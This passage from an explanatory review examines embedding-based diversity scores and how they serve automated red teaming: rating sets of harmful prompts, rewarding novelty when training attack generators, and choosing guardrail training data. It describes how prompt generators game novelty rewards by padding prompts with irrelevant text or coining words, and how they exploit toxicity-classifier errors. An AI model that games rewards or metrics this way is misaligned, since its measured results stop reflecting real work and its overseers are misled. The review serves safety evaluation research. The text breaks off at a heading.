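| Disparity | The same number of topics (50) comes from 10 to 50 broader domains | Tree length |

They used simulated and natural data. The simulated data are random vectors rather than embeddings of text, scattered around topic centres that are in turn scattered around domain centres. The natural data are sentences from English Wikipedia, labelled with the topic of their article and encoded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. One team member read 750 sentences and judged that 17.9% did not fit their labelled topic, though this share did not vary systematically within any of the sequences.

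On the simulated data, six scores, including mean pairwise distance, had a correlation of at least 0.9 for all three components, with little variation between repetitions. On Wikipedia, no score did this, and the average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its simulated value. Graph entropy had the highest average on Wikipedia, at 0.88, compared with 0.85 for cluster inertia (the sum of squared distances from texts to the centres of their clusters), 0.82 for Chamfer distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. No score responded to only one component, so a rise in any score does not show whether the set has gained topics or only become more even.

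Su and colleagues repeated the simulated test with vectors of 256 to 4,096 dimensions. Graph entropy, the Vendi Score and two related scores met the standard at every size, while mean pairwise distance did not meet it at 256 and 1,024 dimensions.

Changing the encoder on the Wikipedia data mattered more. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and strong only on balance with E5-Mistral-7B. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three encoders, tree length correlated better with disparity than graph entropy did (0.70 against 0.61), so the team recommends tree length for measuring disparity.

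They generally recommend replacing mean pairwise distance with a score chosen for the component of interest. If no component matters most, they suggest graph entropy first and the Vendi Score second. The Vendi Score takes about 3% as long as graph entropy to compute on these datasets.

The case for graph entropy rests only on the order of the scores, because the benchmark ignores the size of the differences between them, which can be tiny. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) applied three of the 22 diversity scores in their software package, *emb-diversity*, to 1,000 lines of news and then to equally large mixtures with more sources.

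| Sources in the mixture | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance | Graph entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 0.812 | 6,898.4 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 0.917 | 6,897.5 |
| The above and GitHub | 178.8 | 0.941 | 6,900.9 |
| The above and YouTube | 202.7 | 0.952 | 6,902.2 |

The highest possible graph entropy for 1,000 texts is 1,000 × ln 999, or about 6,906.8, so all four mixtures are within 0.14% of the maximum. Adding the abstracts to the news lowered the score slightly. YouTube alone scored 6,902.6, higher than the mixture of all four sources. Graph entropy may be useful for ranking sets of equal size, but a reader can't judge from its value whether a set is diverse.

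The way Su and colleagues chose their Wikipedia topics also limits the result. They embedded the names of candidate domains with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and repeatedly picked the one farthest from those already chosen, then did the same for the topics within each domain. The benchmark is therefore biased towards topics that an encoder separates well. The main results use a different encoder, so the test isn't fully circular, but Qwen3 is one of the encoders in the robustness check. Most scores did better with Qwen3 than with MiniLM, and the topic selection may be part of the reason.

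Su and colleagues say that anisotropy and hubness may have affected the Wikipedia results, and that they did not separate these effects from the effect of the data. Their simulated vectors spread evenly in all directions within each group, unlike real embeddings. They propose simulating data with the covariance of real sentence embeddings, which would help show how much of the drop in performance comes from the encoder.

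The five household prompts used earlier to illustrate hubs show how hubness could lower a set's diversity score, which here is the total length of the tree. Without the vague request for help "without anyone noticing", the tree connects the two surprise prompts by a link of 0.42, the two forgery prompts by another of 0.42, and the two pairs by one of 0.80, for a total of 1.64. The vague request lies between the other prompts, so adding it allows shorter links. The tree then has four links, of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, and the score falls to 1.58 even though the set has gained a prompt.

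### Comparisons with human ratings

EmbDivBench defines diversity by how the team built the datasets, while other studies ask people to rate it. The best-known ratings come from Tevet and Berant (2021), who had language models produce sets of ten replies to the same input in three tasks: completing a story, answering in a dialogue and continuing a three-word prompt. People rated the diversity of about 200 sets per task on a five-point scale.

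*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compared four scores with these ratings, using five encoders. Its own score, also called PLDiv, is closely related to tree length. The form used here adds up the squared lengths of the links and divides by four, which gives long links more weight, while exact copies still add nothing.

PLDiv did well on two tasks but not on story completion, and duplicate replies are a likely reason. In that task, 118 of 203 sets contained the same reply more than once. The number of unique replies in a set correlated with the human rating at 0.82, so raters seem to have reacted strongly to repetition, which can be detected without an encoder.

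Ba and colleagues then kept only the 85 story sets with ten different replies. The correlations with human ratings now ranged from 0.53 to 0.63 across all scores and encoders:

| Score | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PLDiv | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Vendi Score | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| DCScore | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| MagArea | 0.54 | 0.56 |

DCScore measures how easily each text can be told apart from the others, and MagArea estimates an effective number of texts at many scales of distance. PLDiv came first with every encoder, but it led the Vendi Score by at most 0.033, which is weak evidence that it is better, given 85 sets chosen after the fact. Even the best score explains only about 40% of the variation in the ratings after the copies are removed.

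The ratings are an uncertain standard. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) points out that Tevet and Berant's raters often confused variety with quality. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate sets of four sentences instead. Its preferences matched those of five trained people, who agreed only moderately with one another, in 80.6% of comparisons on average. Mean cosine, Chamfer distance and the Vendi Score each matched GPT-4o's preference in roughly 72% to 81% of cases, depending on which model had written the sentences.

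Mean pairwise distance did almost as well as the other scores here, unlike in EmbDivBench. Set size plausibly explains the difference. Four sentences form only six pairs, so two pairs of paraphrases make up a third of the pairs being averaged. In the evenly copied set of 100 prompts, only about 9% of the pairs are copies.

The study also replaced some sentences with paraphrases, and separately asked the models for nonsense. These are the average scores for sentences by GPT-4-turbo, with distances on a scale from 0 to 1:

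| Set of four sentences | Mean distance | Chamfer distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original sentences | 0.27 | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| Two sentences and a paraphrase of each | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other sentence | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.55 |
| Four nonsensical sentences | 0.42 | 0.35 | 2.63 |

Chamfer distance is close to zero when every sentence in a set has a paraphrase. It triples when one sentence has no paraphrase, although both sets express two ideas and the second is less balanced. The score has the same fault on the invented sets of 100 prompts.

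The nonsensical sentences got the highest score in every column. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess diversity without also assessing quality. This is especially relevant to programs rewarded for writing diverse prompts, because broken or meaningless text can make a set look more varied.

Repeated openings can also make a diversity score disagree with human judgments. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DCScore in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*. They asked three people to rank the diversity of sets that language models had generated at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). DCScore's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.88 and 0.90 in two of the four conditions, and about 0.79 in the other two. In those two, more of the texts began with identical content, which the raters tended to ignore but which still affected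 the score. Red-team prompts often share a template, so a test set's builder could compute the score with and without the template to see how much the template affects it.

### Diversity that helps training

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested how well a training set's diversity scores correlate with the performance of the model trained on it. They built 53 sets of 10,000 instructions with different selection methods and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each. The correlation was 0.76 for summed cosine distance, 0.78 for the Vendi Score and 0.70 for nearest-neighbour (Chamfer) distance. Two measures of vocabulary had correlations of about −0.3.

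Sets with added duplicates exposed opposite errors. Summed distance hardly registered them, because the distances to remote texts dominate the total. Nearest-neighbour distance penalised them too heavily, because a text with an exact copy contributes nothing at all. Yang and colleagues therefore designed NovelSum, which adds up weighted distances:

NovelSum = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (1/rankᵢⱼ)^α × σⱼ^β × dᵢⱼ

Here rankᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the nearest neighbour of i, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. The factor σⱼ is larger when text j lies in a crowded region of a reference collection, and α and β set the strength of the two adjustments. NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with performance, though its designers had already seen how the other scores failed on the same 53 sets.

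The crowding factor σⱼ gives more weight to small distances in dense areas such as mathematics and code, because texts with very similar vectors there can still contain different information. Red-team prompts may also form such an area. But σⱼ enlarges all the distances to a text by the same factor, whether the texts differ in wording or in harm. Performance after training is also a different goal from test coverage, since examples of a rare harm may add little to a model's average performance and still reveal the one failure that a tester needs to find.

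### Semantic and style encoders can disagree

The same formula can measure different kinds of diversity, depending on the encoder. In the *emb-diversity* study, Su and colleagues compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions. They encoded all the essays twice, first with all-mpnet-base-v2, which is meant to capture meaning, and then with an encoder trained to recognise writing style regardless of content.

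| Score | Meaning: people | Meaning: models | Style: people | Style: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Graph entropy | 5,539.1 | 5,538.9 | 5,369.2 | 5,319.6 |

The two collections are almost equally diverse in meaning, as one would expect from essays on the same questions, but the average distance in style is almost four times as large between the human essays as between those in the other collection. Scores can be compared only within one encoder, because the two encoders have different baselines. The drop from 89.0 for meaning to 3.3 for style in the human essays therefore does not mean that people vary their content 27 times as much as their style.

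A test set with varied topics but a uniform style may need more rewordings, while one with varied styles but few topics may need new subject matter. In EmbDivBench, the scores failed to track topic diversity when Su and colleagues used a style encoder. Scores from an encoder for meaning could similarly fail to track diversity in harm.

### From general text to harmful prompts

None of these studies used sets of harmful prompts, but they support some conclusions that depend only on the formulas, not on the subject matter. Mean pairwise distance is a poor detector of copies in any large set, and the Vendi Score changes with the encoder's baseline. The Wikipedia results also give some reason to expect that graph entropy or tree length would detect a red-team set shrinking from 50 well-separated topics to 10.

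They provide no evidence that a higher score means more kinds of harm. All five scores take pairwise distances or similarities as their only input, so they inherit any error in them. In the household example, the question about the hidden present was 0.15 from its rewording and 0.12 from the question about the hidden diary. Consider each pair as a set of two prompts:

| Score | Present question and its rewording (one rule broken) | Present question and diary question (two rules broken) |
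|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, Chamfer distance and tree length | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Vendi Score | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Graph entropy | 0 | 0 |

Four of the scores rate the pair with one harm as more diverse. Graph entropy can't distinguish the pairs because each prompt has only one distance. None of these formulas ranks the pairs correctly.

Another experiment by Ba and colleagues shows how a test of such scores can miss this problem. They took 400 instructions and replaced up to 75% of them with the nearest available neighbours of those that remained. PLDiv tracked the share of unreplaced instructions more closely than the other scores, although its value fell by only 20%. But they chose the replacements with the same encoder they used to measure diversity, and the replacements had an average cosine of only about 0.5 with the originals, so some may have been quite different requests. If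 a safety team defined redundancy in the same way, a score could pass the test even if it counted a new harm described in familiar words as a repeat.

A more relevant test would adapt the design of EmbDivBench to prompts that people have labelled by type of harm. The builder would draw equal-sized subsets with, for example, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 types of harm, with the same text length and templates, and check whether the score rises. A second sequence would hold the types of harm constant and add only rewordings. A useful score would rise in the first sequence and stay nearly flat in the second. If it rises just as much in the second, a count of harm categories is the better summary of coverage.

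## Novelty rewards in automated red teaming

Besides scoring existing prompts, developers use embedding distance in automated red teaming to train the model that writes them. In each round of training, a language model called the generator writes a test prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model scores how harmful the reply is. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. A novelty reward adds to a prompt's score when its embedding is far from those of earlier prompts.

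### Training on success alone

Generators that learn only from success tend to repeat themselves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three training runs with a generator of 14 billion parameters. The only reward was for getting a harmful reply from the target, which received safety training of its own along the way. Before training and after each of 24 updates, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava compared the later spread of the prompts with the initial one:

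diversity retention = Σ d_b(after training) / Σ d_b(before training)

Here d_b is the average cosine distance between the prompts for request b, and the sums run over the requests.

| After 24 updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diversity retention among prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests on which the first prompt succeeded, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
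| Average prompt length, as a multiple of the initial length | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Share of successes under the most common strategy label | 79% | 63% | 32% |

In two runs, the spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its initial value before it fell, so a short trial would have suggested that it was increasing.

Prompt length explains part of the loss. Even before training, pairs of long prompts lay closer together than pairs of short ones, and the prompts grew longer in all three runs. The comparison by length corrects for this only partly, because in runs 1 and 3 more than 90% of the later pairs fell into the longest of three length bands, which has no upper limit.

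The distances are also a poor measure of how varied the strategies were. Runs 1 and 3 kept almost the same spread, but a single strategy label covered 79% of the successes in one and 32% in the other. The labels are rough because they were assigned automatically, using the same encoder to compare the successes with short descriptions.

The experiment had no group with a novelty reward, so it documents the problem but does not test that remedy. Tava also decided to stop training after intermediate results had fallen below the preset threshold, which makes the confidence intervals too optimistic.

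### The rewards in curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues trace the repetition to the reward itself, in which nothing favours a new prompt over one that already works. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, is the origin of the distance-based rewards discussed here. The reward for a prompt x with reply y is, slightly simplified,

R(y) − β ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] − λ_E ln π(x) + λ_W W(x) + λ_C C(x)

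R(y) is the judge's score. π(x) is the probability that the generator writes x, and π₀(x) is the probability under an ordinary language model. The β term therefore penalises text that would be unusual in ordinary language, while the λ_E term rewards randomness. The last two terms reward novelty:

W(x) = −Σₙ BLEUₙ(x, earlier prompts)

C(x) = −average of cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over all earlier prompts x′

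BLEU is roughly the share of a prompt's n-word sequences that also occur in the earlier prompts. The formula for C here uses an average. Hong and colleagues' published formula uses a sum, but they also describe the term as bounded, which implies averaging. They weight W and C at 1 and the randomness term at 0.01.

The word-overlap term has the same weakness as embedding distance, but more severely. If the only earlier prompt is the household question about the hidden present, the question about the hidden diary shares 8 of its 10 two-word sequences with that prompt, while the rewording of the present question shares only 2 of 16. The rewording therefore gets the larger word-novelty reward, although only the diary question breaks a new rule.

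Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately on a task where the generator extends the opening words of film reviews. The randomness bonus slightly raised embedding diversity but left word diversity unchanged. The word-overlap reward raised both, and all three terms together gave the highest diversity and a similar share of toxic replies. Sampling at a higher temperature helped much less. The two diversity measures closely resemble the two novelty rewards, so these gains mainly confirm that the training worked as intended.

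An alternative is to reward variety in the target's replies. In the same study, this did not make the prompts varied, because a generator can repeat a prompt that draws a different reply each time.

Meaningless text can easily score as novel, as the nonsensical sentences in the study by Zhang and colleagues showed. The β term helps prevent this. For tasks where prompts should look like user instructions, Hong and colleagues add a penalty based on a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is gibberish. They also warn that the novelty weights need tuning, since novelty can otherwise dominate the reward.

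### All earlier prompts or only the nearest

Averaging over the whole archive of earlier prompts has an unwelcome consequence. If every vector has length 1 and m is the archive's average vector, then

average distance from x to the archive = 1 − φ(x) · m

The score is highest for a vector that points directly away from m. The generator can therefore raise its score by moving in that direction, even if many earlier prompts already lie there. Adding a prompt to a large archive also hardly changes m.

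Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, show that a near-copy of the latest prompt earns almost the same reward as the original, with a difference that shrinks towards zero as the archive grows. They replace the full average with one over the k nearest earlier prompts, with k = 16:

C_near(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over the k nearest x′

Suppose the archive holds 100,000 prompts, and a new prompt lies at a distance of 0.8 from each. If the generator keeps repeating the new prompt, the two rewards behave very differently. The table shows both rewards as distances.

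| Copies already in the archive | Average distance to all prompts | Average distance to the 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.79999 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.7999 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.7999 | 0 |

With the full average, halving the score would take about 100,000 copies. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues saw that prompts from curiosity-driven runs extended mainly in one direction in a two-dimensional projection, while those from DiveR-CT covered the space more evenly.

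DiveR-CT changes a second part of the reward too. It requires the harm score to reach a set level on average instead of maximising it, which leaves the generator freer to pursue novelty. To isolate the effect of the neighbours, Zhao and colleagues varied only their number, with about 69% of the prompts succeeding in each version:

| Prompts in the novelty reward | Average distance | Vendi Score from embeddings | Vendi Score from word sequences |
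|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nearest | 0.391 | 0.123 | 0.964 |
| All earlier prompts | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.896 |
| Nearest only | 0.388 | 0.113 | 0.899 |

The Vendi Scores here are fractions, presumably the effective number of prompts divided by the actual number. Averaging over the whole archive gave the highest average distance, which it directly rewards, and scored lower than averaging over 16 neighbours on the other two measures. But each figure is based on three runs, and none of the differences is much larger than the standard errors.

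Adding the 16-neighbour reward to the curiosity-driven method had a clearer effect. It raised the average distance from 0.355 to 0.387 and the embedding Vendi Score from 0.083 to 0.102, at similar success rates. The full DiveR-CT method reached 0.402 and 0.128, so the change to the harm score seems to help as well.

The same encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produced both the reward and the embedding scores. In a more independent test, Zhao and colleagues trained target models to refuse the successful prompts from each method. The models trained on DiveR-CT's prompts were the most robust on separate red-team benchmarks.

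The judge also affects which harms a generator finds. When Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, replaced the toxicity classifier as the judge, DiveR-CT began to produce cybersecurity prompts that had not appeared before. The other methods did not, even with the new judge. A novelty reward can encourage the generator to explore, but the judge must be able to detect the new harms it finds.

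### Separating style from goal

If a set of prompts already covers many goals, a developer may want to reward only new ways of asking. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) try to do this in two stages in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a study from OpenAI. First, a language model produces a varied list of goals, each with an example prompt and a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. The generator then writes a sequence of prompts for each goal and earns a reward for making each one unlike those before it.

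To limit this reward to style, they remove the part of each embedding that they attribute to the goal:

φ_style(x) = φ(x) − Pφ(x), with P = QQᵀ

style novelty(x) = 1 − max over earlier x′ of cos(φ_style(x), φ_style(x′))

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the embeddings of the example prompts in the current training batch. Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part that lies in this span, so subtracting the result from the original vector removes that part.

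The method assumes that the span contains the goals and little of the style. But an example prompt has a style of its own. Suppose an example has the vector 0.8g + 0.6s, where g stands for its goal and s for its style. A new prompt with the same goal and a different style has the vector 0.8g + 0.6t, where g, s and t are perpendicular and have length 1. Ideally, only 0.6t would remain after the subtraction. With this one example in the batch, the result is instead

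0.288g − 0.384s + 0.6t

About a third of the goal component remains, and part of the example's style has been subtracted. Adding examples to the batch removes more of the goal but can also remove more of the style. If the batch had as many linearly independent examples as the encoder has dimensions, nothing would remain.

The results below are for the task of provoking unsafe replies, averaged over three training runs per method. Distances are averages over pairs of prompts.

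| Training reward | Overall distance | Style distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal questions and closeness to the goal's example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus overall novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus style novelty | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Here too, each novelty reward did best on its own measure. The style distances are probably larger partly because the projection also removes much of the component shared by all the embeddings, so the two distance columns are not comparable. The curiosity-driven figures are also unstable, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points in the success rate. This version compared each prompt only with the last ten batches, not the whole archive.

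Beutel and colleagues judged whether the replies were unsafe and also whether they fulfilled the particular goal from the list of harms. With a novelty reward, the overall distance between prompts rose from 0.11 to 0.15 or 0.14, but only 3% of replies fulfilled the goal, compared with 15% without the reward. The team attributes the low figures to the generator often optimizing for the general safety score and largely ignoring the goal question.

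*PersonaTeaming* takes the simpler approach mentioned earlier, subtracting each seed prompt's embedding before comparing the results. This measures how varied the edits are, which can differ from how varied the final prompts are. Suppose two seeds with perpendicular unit vectors a and b both lead to the same final prompt, whose unit vector p is perpendicular to both. The differences p − a and p − b have a cosine of 0.5, so two identical prompts would score 0.5 on cosine distance. If the same edit instead shifts two unrelated seeds by the same vector, the score is 0, even though the final prompts may concern different harms. The measure is useful for comparing ways of editing prompts, but not for judging whether the resulting set is diverse.

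### Why optimisation is a harder test

Suppose a novelty score is the sum of a real difference in harm and an unrelated artefact, both normally distributed and independent. Among prompts that score s above average, the real difference exceeds its own average by

s × σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²)

where σ_h and σ_a are the standard deviations of the real difference and the artefact. If the artefact varies twice as much, only a fifth of a high score reflects harm. This applies to any selection by score, even from a fixed pool of prompts. Training adds a further problem because the generator writes new prompts, and can increase whichever source of distance is easiest to change without losing the reward for success.

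Irrelevant text is one such source. Beutel and colleagues found that their generator could easily increase measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a length penalty. They do not report how large the effect was.

A calculation with the household example suggests that very little text would be enough. The calculation uses two copies of the same request, each followed by its own irrelevant sentences. It again assumes that an encoder averages the sentence vectors and that any two different sentences are 0.8 apart.

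| Irrelevant sentences in each prompt | Distance between the two prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.26 |
| 99 | 0.04 |

Adding one sentence to an exact repeat of a prompt makes it look new. Very long additions bring the prompts closer together again, because each prompt's embedding becomes an average of many sentences. This may be why adding arbitrary text raised diversity in one study, while longer prompts were closer together in Tava's.

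It also suggests that a length penalty is only a partial remedy. The penalty Beutel and colleagues use does not affect prompts below a length of 100 and at most halves the reward for longer ones, so a short irrelevant sentence could go unpenalized.

Novelty rewards don't always lead to longer prompts. Prompts became shorter during training in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which capped them at 50 tokens. Tava's prompts grew without any novelty reward, so growth alone does not prove that a generator is exploiting distance.

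The evidence on format is weaker. Zhao and colleagues print ten example prompts from a curiosity-driven generator, and six contain invented compounds, made by running words together or joining them with hyphens. New compounds lower word overlap and may also change a prompt's embedding. They appeared even though the set-up penalised gibberish. The novelty reward may have caused them, but nobody tested this by comparing how often the same generator invents compounds with and without the reward.

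A generator can exploit errors in the toxicity classifier as well as in the distance measure. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model with safety training. The four examples in the main text are harmless questions, about subjects such as becoming a doctor or playing college football. In the first, the model told the user that a language model cannot become a doctor. This reply is confused but seems harmless, yet the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. At least some of the 196 successes therefore look like classifier errors, and a novelty reward would encourage the generator to find many different errors of this kind.

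Zhao and colleagues checked for this problem by rescoring the prompts with a toxicity classifier not used in training. The success rate fell most for the generator that had learned from success alone. Developers can check novelty in a similar way by measuring the final prompts with a different encoder, comparing prompts of similar length, and reading a sample. Beutel and colleagues read their curiosity-driven prompts and found them fairly uniform, although they had seemed highly diverse on the metrics.

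### A grid instead of a distance

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, which they revised in 2026, argue that large embedding distances do not guarantee meaningfully different prompts. They replace distance with a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles of prompt, 154 cells in all. During training, the method picks a cell, instructs a generator to write a prompt for it, and calculates the reward as

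P(category | prompt, reply) × P(style | prompt) × toxicity of the reply

One judge model estimates the first and last factors, and another estimates the style. The method trains four generators, each specialising in a different style, and stores successful prompts by cell so that a common type cannot crowd out the rest.

In the household example, the rows of such a grid could be the three rules. The grid would then make a distinction that no cut-off on distance could, by placing the question about the present and its rewording in one row and the question about the diary in another, however similar its wording.

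The evaluation uses coverage, which is the share of cells with at least one prompt, and a quality-diversity score, which is the sum of the highest toxicity scores from each filled cell. The strongest competitor, GFlowNets, samples prompts in proportion to their reward and uses edit distance and embedding distance to keep near-copies out of its memory. The last column below shows the quality-diversity score divided by the number of filled cells.

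| Target model | Coverage, GFlowNets → grid method | Quality-diversity score | Toxicity per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 96% | 80.2 → 102.2 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% → 98% | 77.0 → 93.9 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% → 98% | 101.3 → 130.2 | 0.82 → 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues report improvements of 25.97% in the quality-diversity score and 27.63% in coverage, which match the average relative gains over GFlowNets in the table. Coverage rose by 21 percentage points on average. The two improvements are largely the same result, because toxicity per filled cell barely changed and the higher quality-diversity score comes mostly from filling more cells.

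The comparison uses the grid that the new method optimises, whereas GFlowNets were not instructed to fill its cells. A generator given such instructions in ordinary fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, already reached coverage of 75%, 83% and 82% on the three targets, at least as high as GFlowNets. Much of the advantage in coverage may therefore come from telling the generator which cells to aim for.

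However, the result doesn't depend on one style judge. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, the grid method's quality-diversity score was still 25% to 34% higher than that of GFlowNets. This check shows that the style labels are fairly robust, but it kept the same grid and the original toxicity scores, so it doesn't show that the grid is the right measure of diversity.

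A grid avoids rewarding distance for its own sake, but a generator can still exploit a judge that assigns the wrong label. The result also depends on how well the categories divide up the possible harms. Adding a second prompt to a cell doesn't raise coverage. If the question about the present is already in its cell, a direct question about an uncle's surprise party doesn't increase coverage, even if it would expose a different failure. Embedding distance could still help to choose among prompts within a cell, where the category of harm is the same and the tester wants variety in topic or wording.

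## Choosing and generating guardrail data by position in embedding space

Developers of guardrail models often have more candidate prompts than they can label or train on. Some use embedding distance to choose a smaller set, and some also use it to guide how they generate new prompts. Both uses assume that prompts spread widely over the embedding space cover more kinds of harm than the same number of prompts chosen at random.

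### Farthest-point selection

Farthest-point selection starts with at least one chosen prompt. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that is farthest from its nearest chosen prompt:

next prompt = the candidate i with the largest value of min over chosen j of d(i, j)

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this rule to choose images for people to label. They wanted a small covering radius, the largest distance from any item to its nearest chosen item. Finding the smallest possible radius is the k-centre problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for many large sets, but the rule's radius is never more than twice the smallest possible.

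To prove this, suppose k picks leave one prompt at a distance r from its nearest pick. The k picks and that prompt are then all at least r apart. Under any other choice of k centres, two of these k + 1 prompts must share a nearest centre, and by the triangle inequality at least one of the two lies r/2 or more from it. The triangle inequality holds for the straight-line distance between vectors of length 1, but not for cosine distance. Both distances rank pairs in the same order, so the rule picks the same prompts with either. Cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance, so the factor of 2 becomes 4.

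We can apply the rule to six prompts for the household assistant. Five are familiar, and the sixth, X, is a fragment of broken text that contains no request. X is 0.95 from every other prompt, while familiar prompts on different topics are 0.80 apart.

| Order | Prompt | Distance to nearest chosen prompt | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **A:** the hidden present | – | spoiling a surprise |
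| 1 | **X:** broken text | 0.95 | none |
| 2 | **D:** the note in a teacher's name | 0.80 | forgery |
| 3 | **L:** the letter from a coach | 0.42 | forgery |
| 4 | **B:** a rewording of A | 0.15 | spoiling a surprise |
| 5 | **C:** the hidden diary | 0.12 | prying |

The rule picks both the broken text (X) and the first forgery request because each is far from everything chosen so far. The question about the diary (C), the only one about prying, comes last. Deleting the broken text beforehand would free a place, but the diary question would still come last.

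Sener and Savarese support their method by proving that if every image lies close to a labelled one, a classifier that fits the labelled images perfectly will also do well on the rest. The proof assumes that the probability of each label changes gradually with position. In the household example, the broken rule changes over a distance of only 0.12, so a small covering radius guarantees little.

### Experiments with outliers

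Sener and Savarese recognised that outliers are a weakness of the k-centre approach. Their full method searches for a better solution than the simple rule finds, and can leave up to one image in 10,000 uncovered. It beat random selection on three image-classification tasks and was slightly more accurate than the simple rule on the one task where they compared the two. Because the two methods differ in both their search and their treatment of outliers, that comparison doesn't show how much outliers had reduced the simple rule's accuracy.

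*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later applied the simple rule to clean and corrupted images, with much worse results. Small selections led to poor accuracy in both cases. The rule picked oddities from the clean images, such as an overexposed sunset and cars half hidden by bushes, and blurred and noisy pictures from the corrupted set. It added typical images only after the selection had grown large. Sener and Savarese began with a random pool of labelled images, which may be why they did not have this problem.

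*Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) also criticises the farthest-point rule because it increases diversity but reduces relevance. Its method groups the data into clusters and then samples at random, with a probability that rises with an item's distance from the nearest cluster centre and with the model's error at that centre. An outlier is still more likely to be selected than a typical item, but it is no longer certain to be. The method's mathematical guarantee concerns the average error over the whole dataset, to which a rare harm contributes very little.

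Another remedy keeps the farthest-point rule but adds randomness. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (2023) assumes that the data contain about z outliers. At each step, the method samples at random from slightly more than z of the farthest points. It may leave about z points uncovered at the end. If a rare harm has fewer than z examples, the method can discard all of them along with the broken text.

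### Determinantal selection

Determinantal selection judges a whole set at once. Let L be the matrix of cosine similarities between all candidates, and let L_S be the part of it that belongs to a set S. For sets of a fixed size, the method draws S with a probability proportional to a determinant:

P(S) ∝ det(L_S)

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the prompts' vectors span. For two prompts whose vectors have cosine similarity c, it is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones. The table gives the determinant for four possible sets of three household prompts.

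| Set | Determinant | Rules covered |
|---|---|---|
| A, D and X (broken text) | 0.96 | 2 |
| A, D and L | 0.63 | 2 |
| A, B and D | 0.27 | 2 |
| A, C and D | 0.22 | 3 |

The only set here that covers all three rules has the lowest determinant. A random draw could still select it, but many developers instead search for the set with the largest determinant, which excludes it. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used such a search to choose reference questions, not safety data, and found only a small improvement over uniform random sampling. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used determinantal selection to remove repeats from 400 safety rules written by GPT-4.

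A developer can also weight prompts by relevance, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *SPARD*, a method for preserving a model's safety training while a customer fine-tunes it. They give each candidate safety example a score qᵢ, its highest cosine similarity to any of the customer's examples, and change the formula to

P(S) ∝ det(L_S) × Π qᵢ^(2β), with the product over all i in S

The parameter β sets the strength of the weighting. A relevance weight can keep out broken text, but it also gives less weight to examples of any rare harm that is unlike the customer's data.

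In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples and varied how similar the safety examples were to this mixture. The attack success rate fell from 68.8% at low similarity to 11.4% at moderate-to-high similarity, then rose to 16.6% when the average similarity reached about 0.94. They attribute the rise to redundancy among the safety examples, but the experiment did not vary redundancy separately. Some of the safety examples came from the same dataset as the harmful examples, BeaverTails, so high similarity may partly reflect a shared source.

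### Distance thresholds

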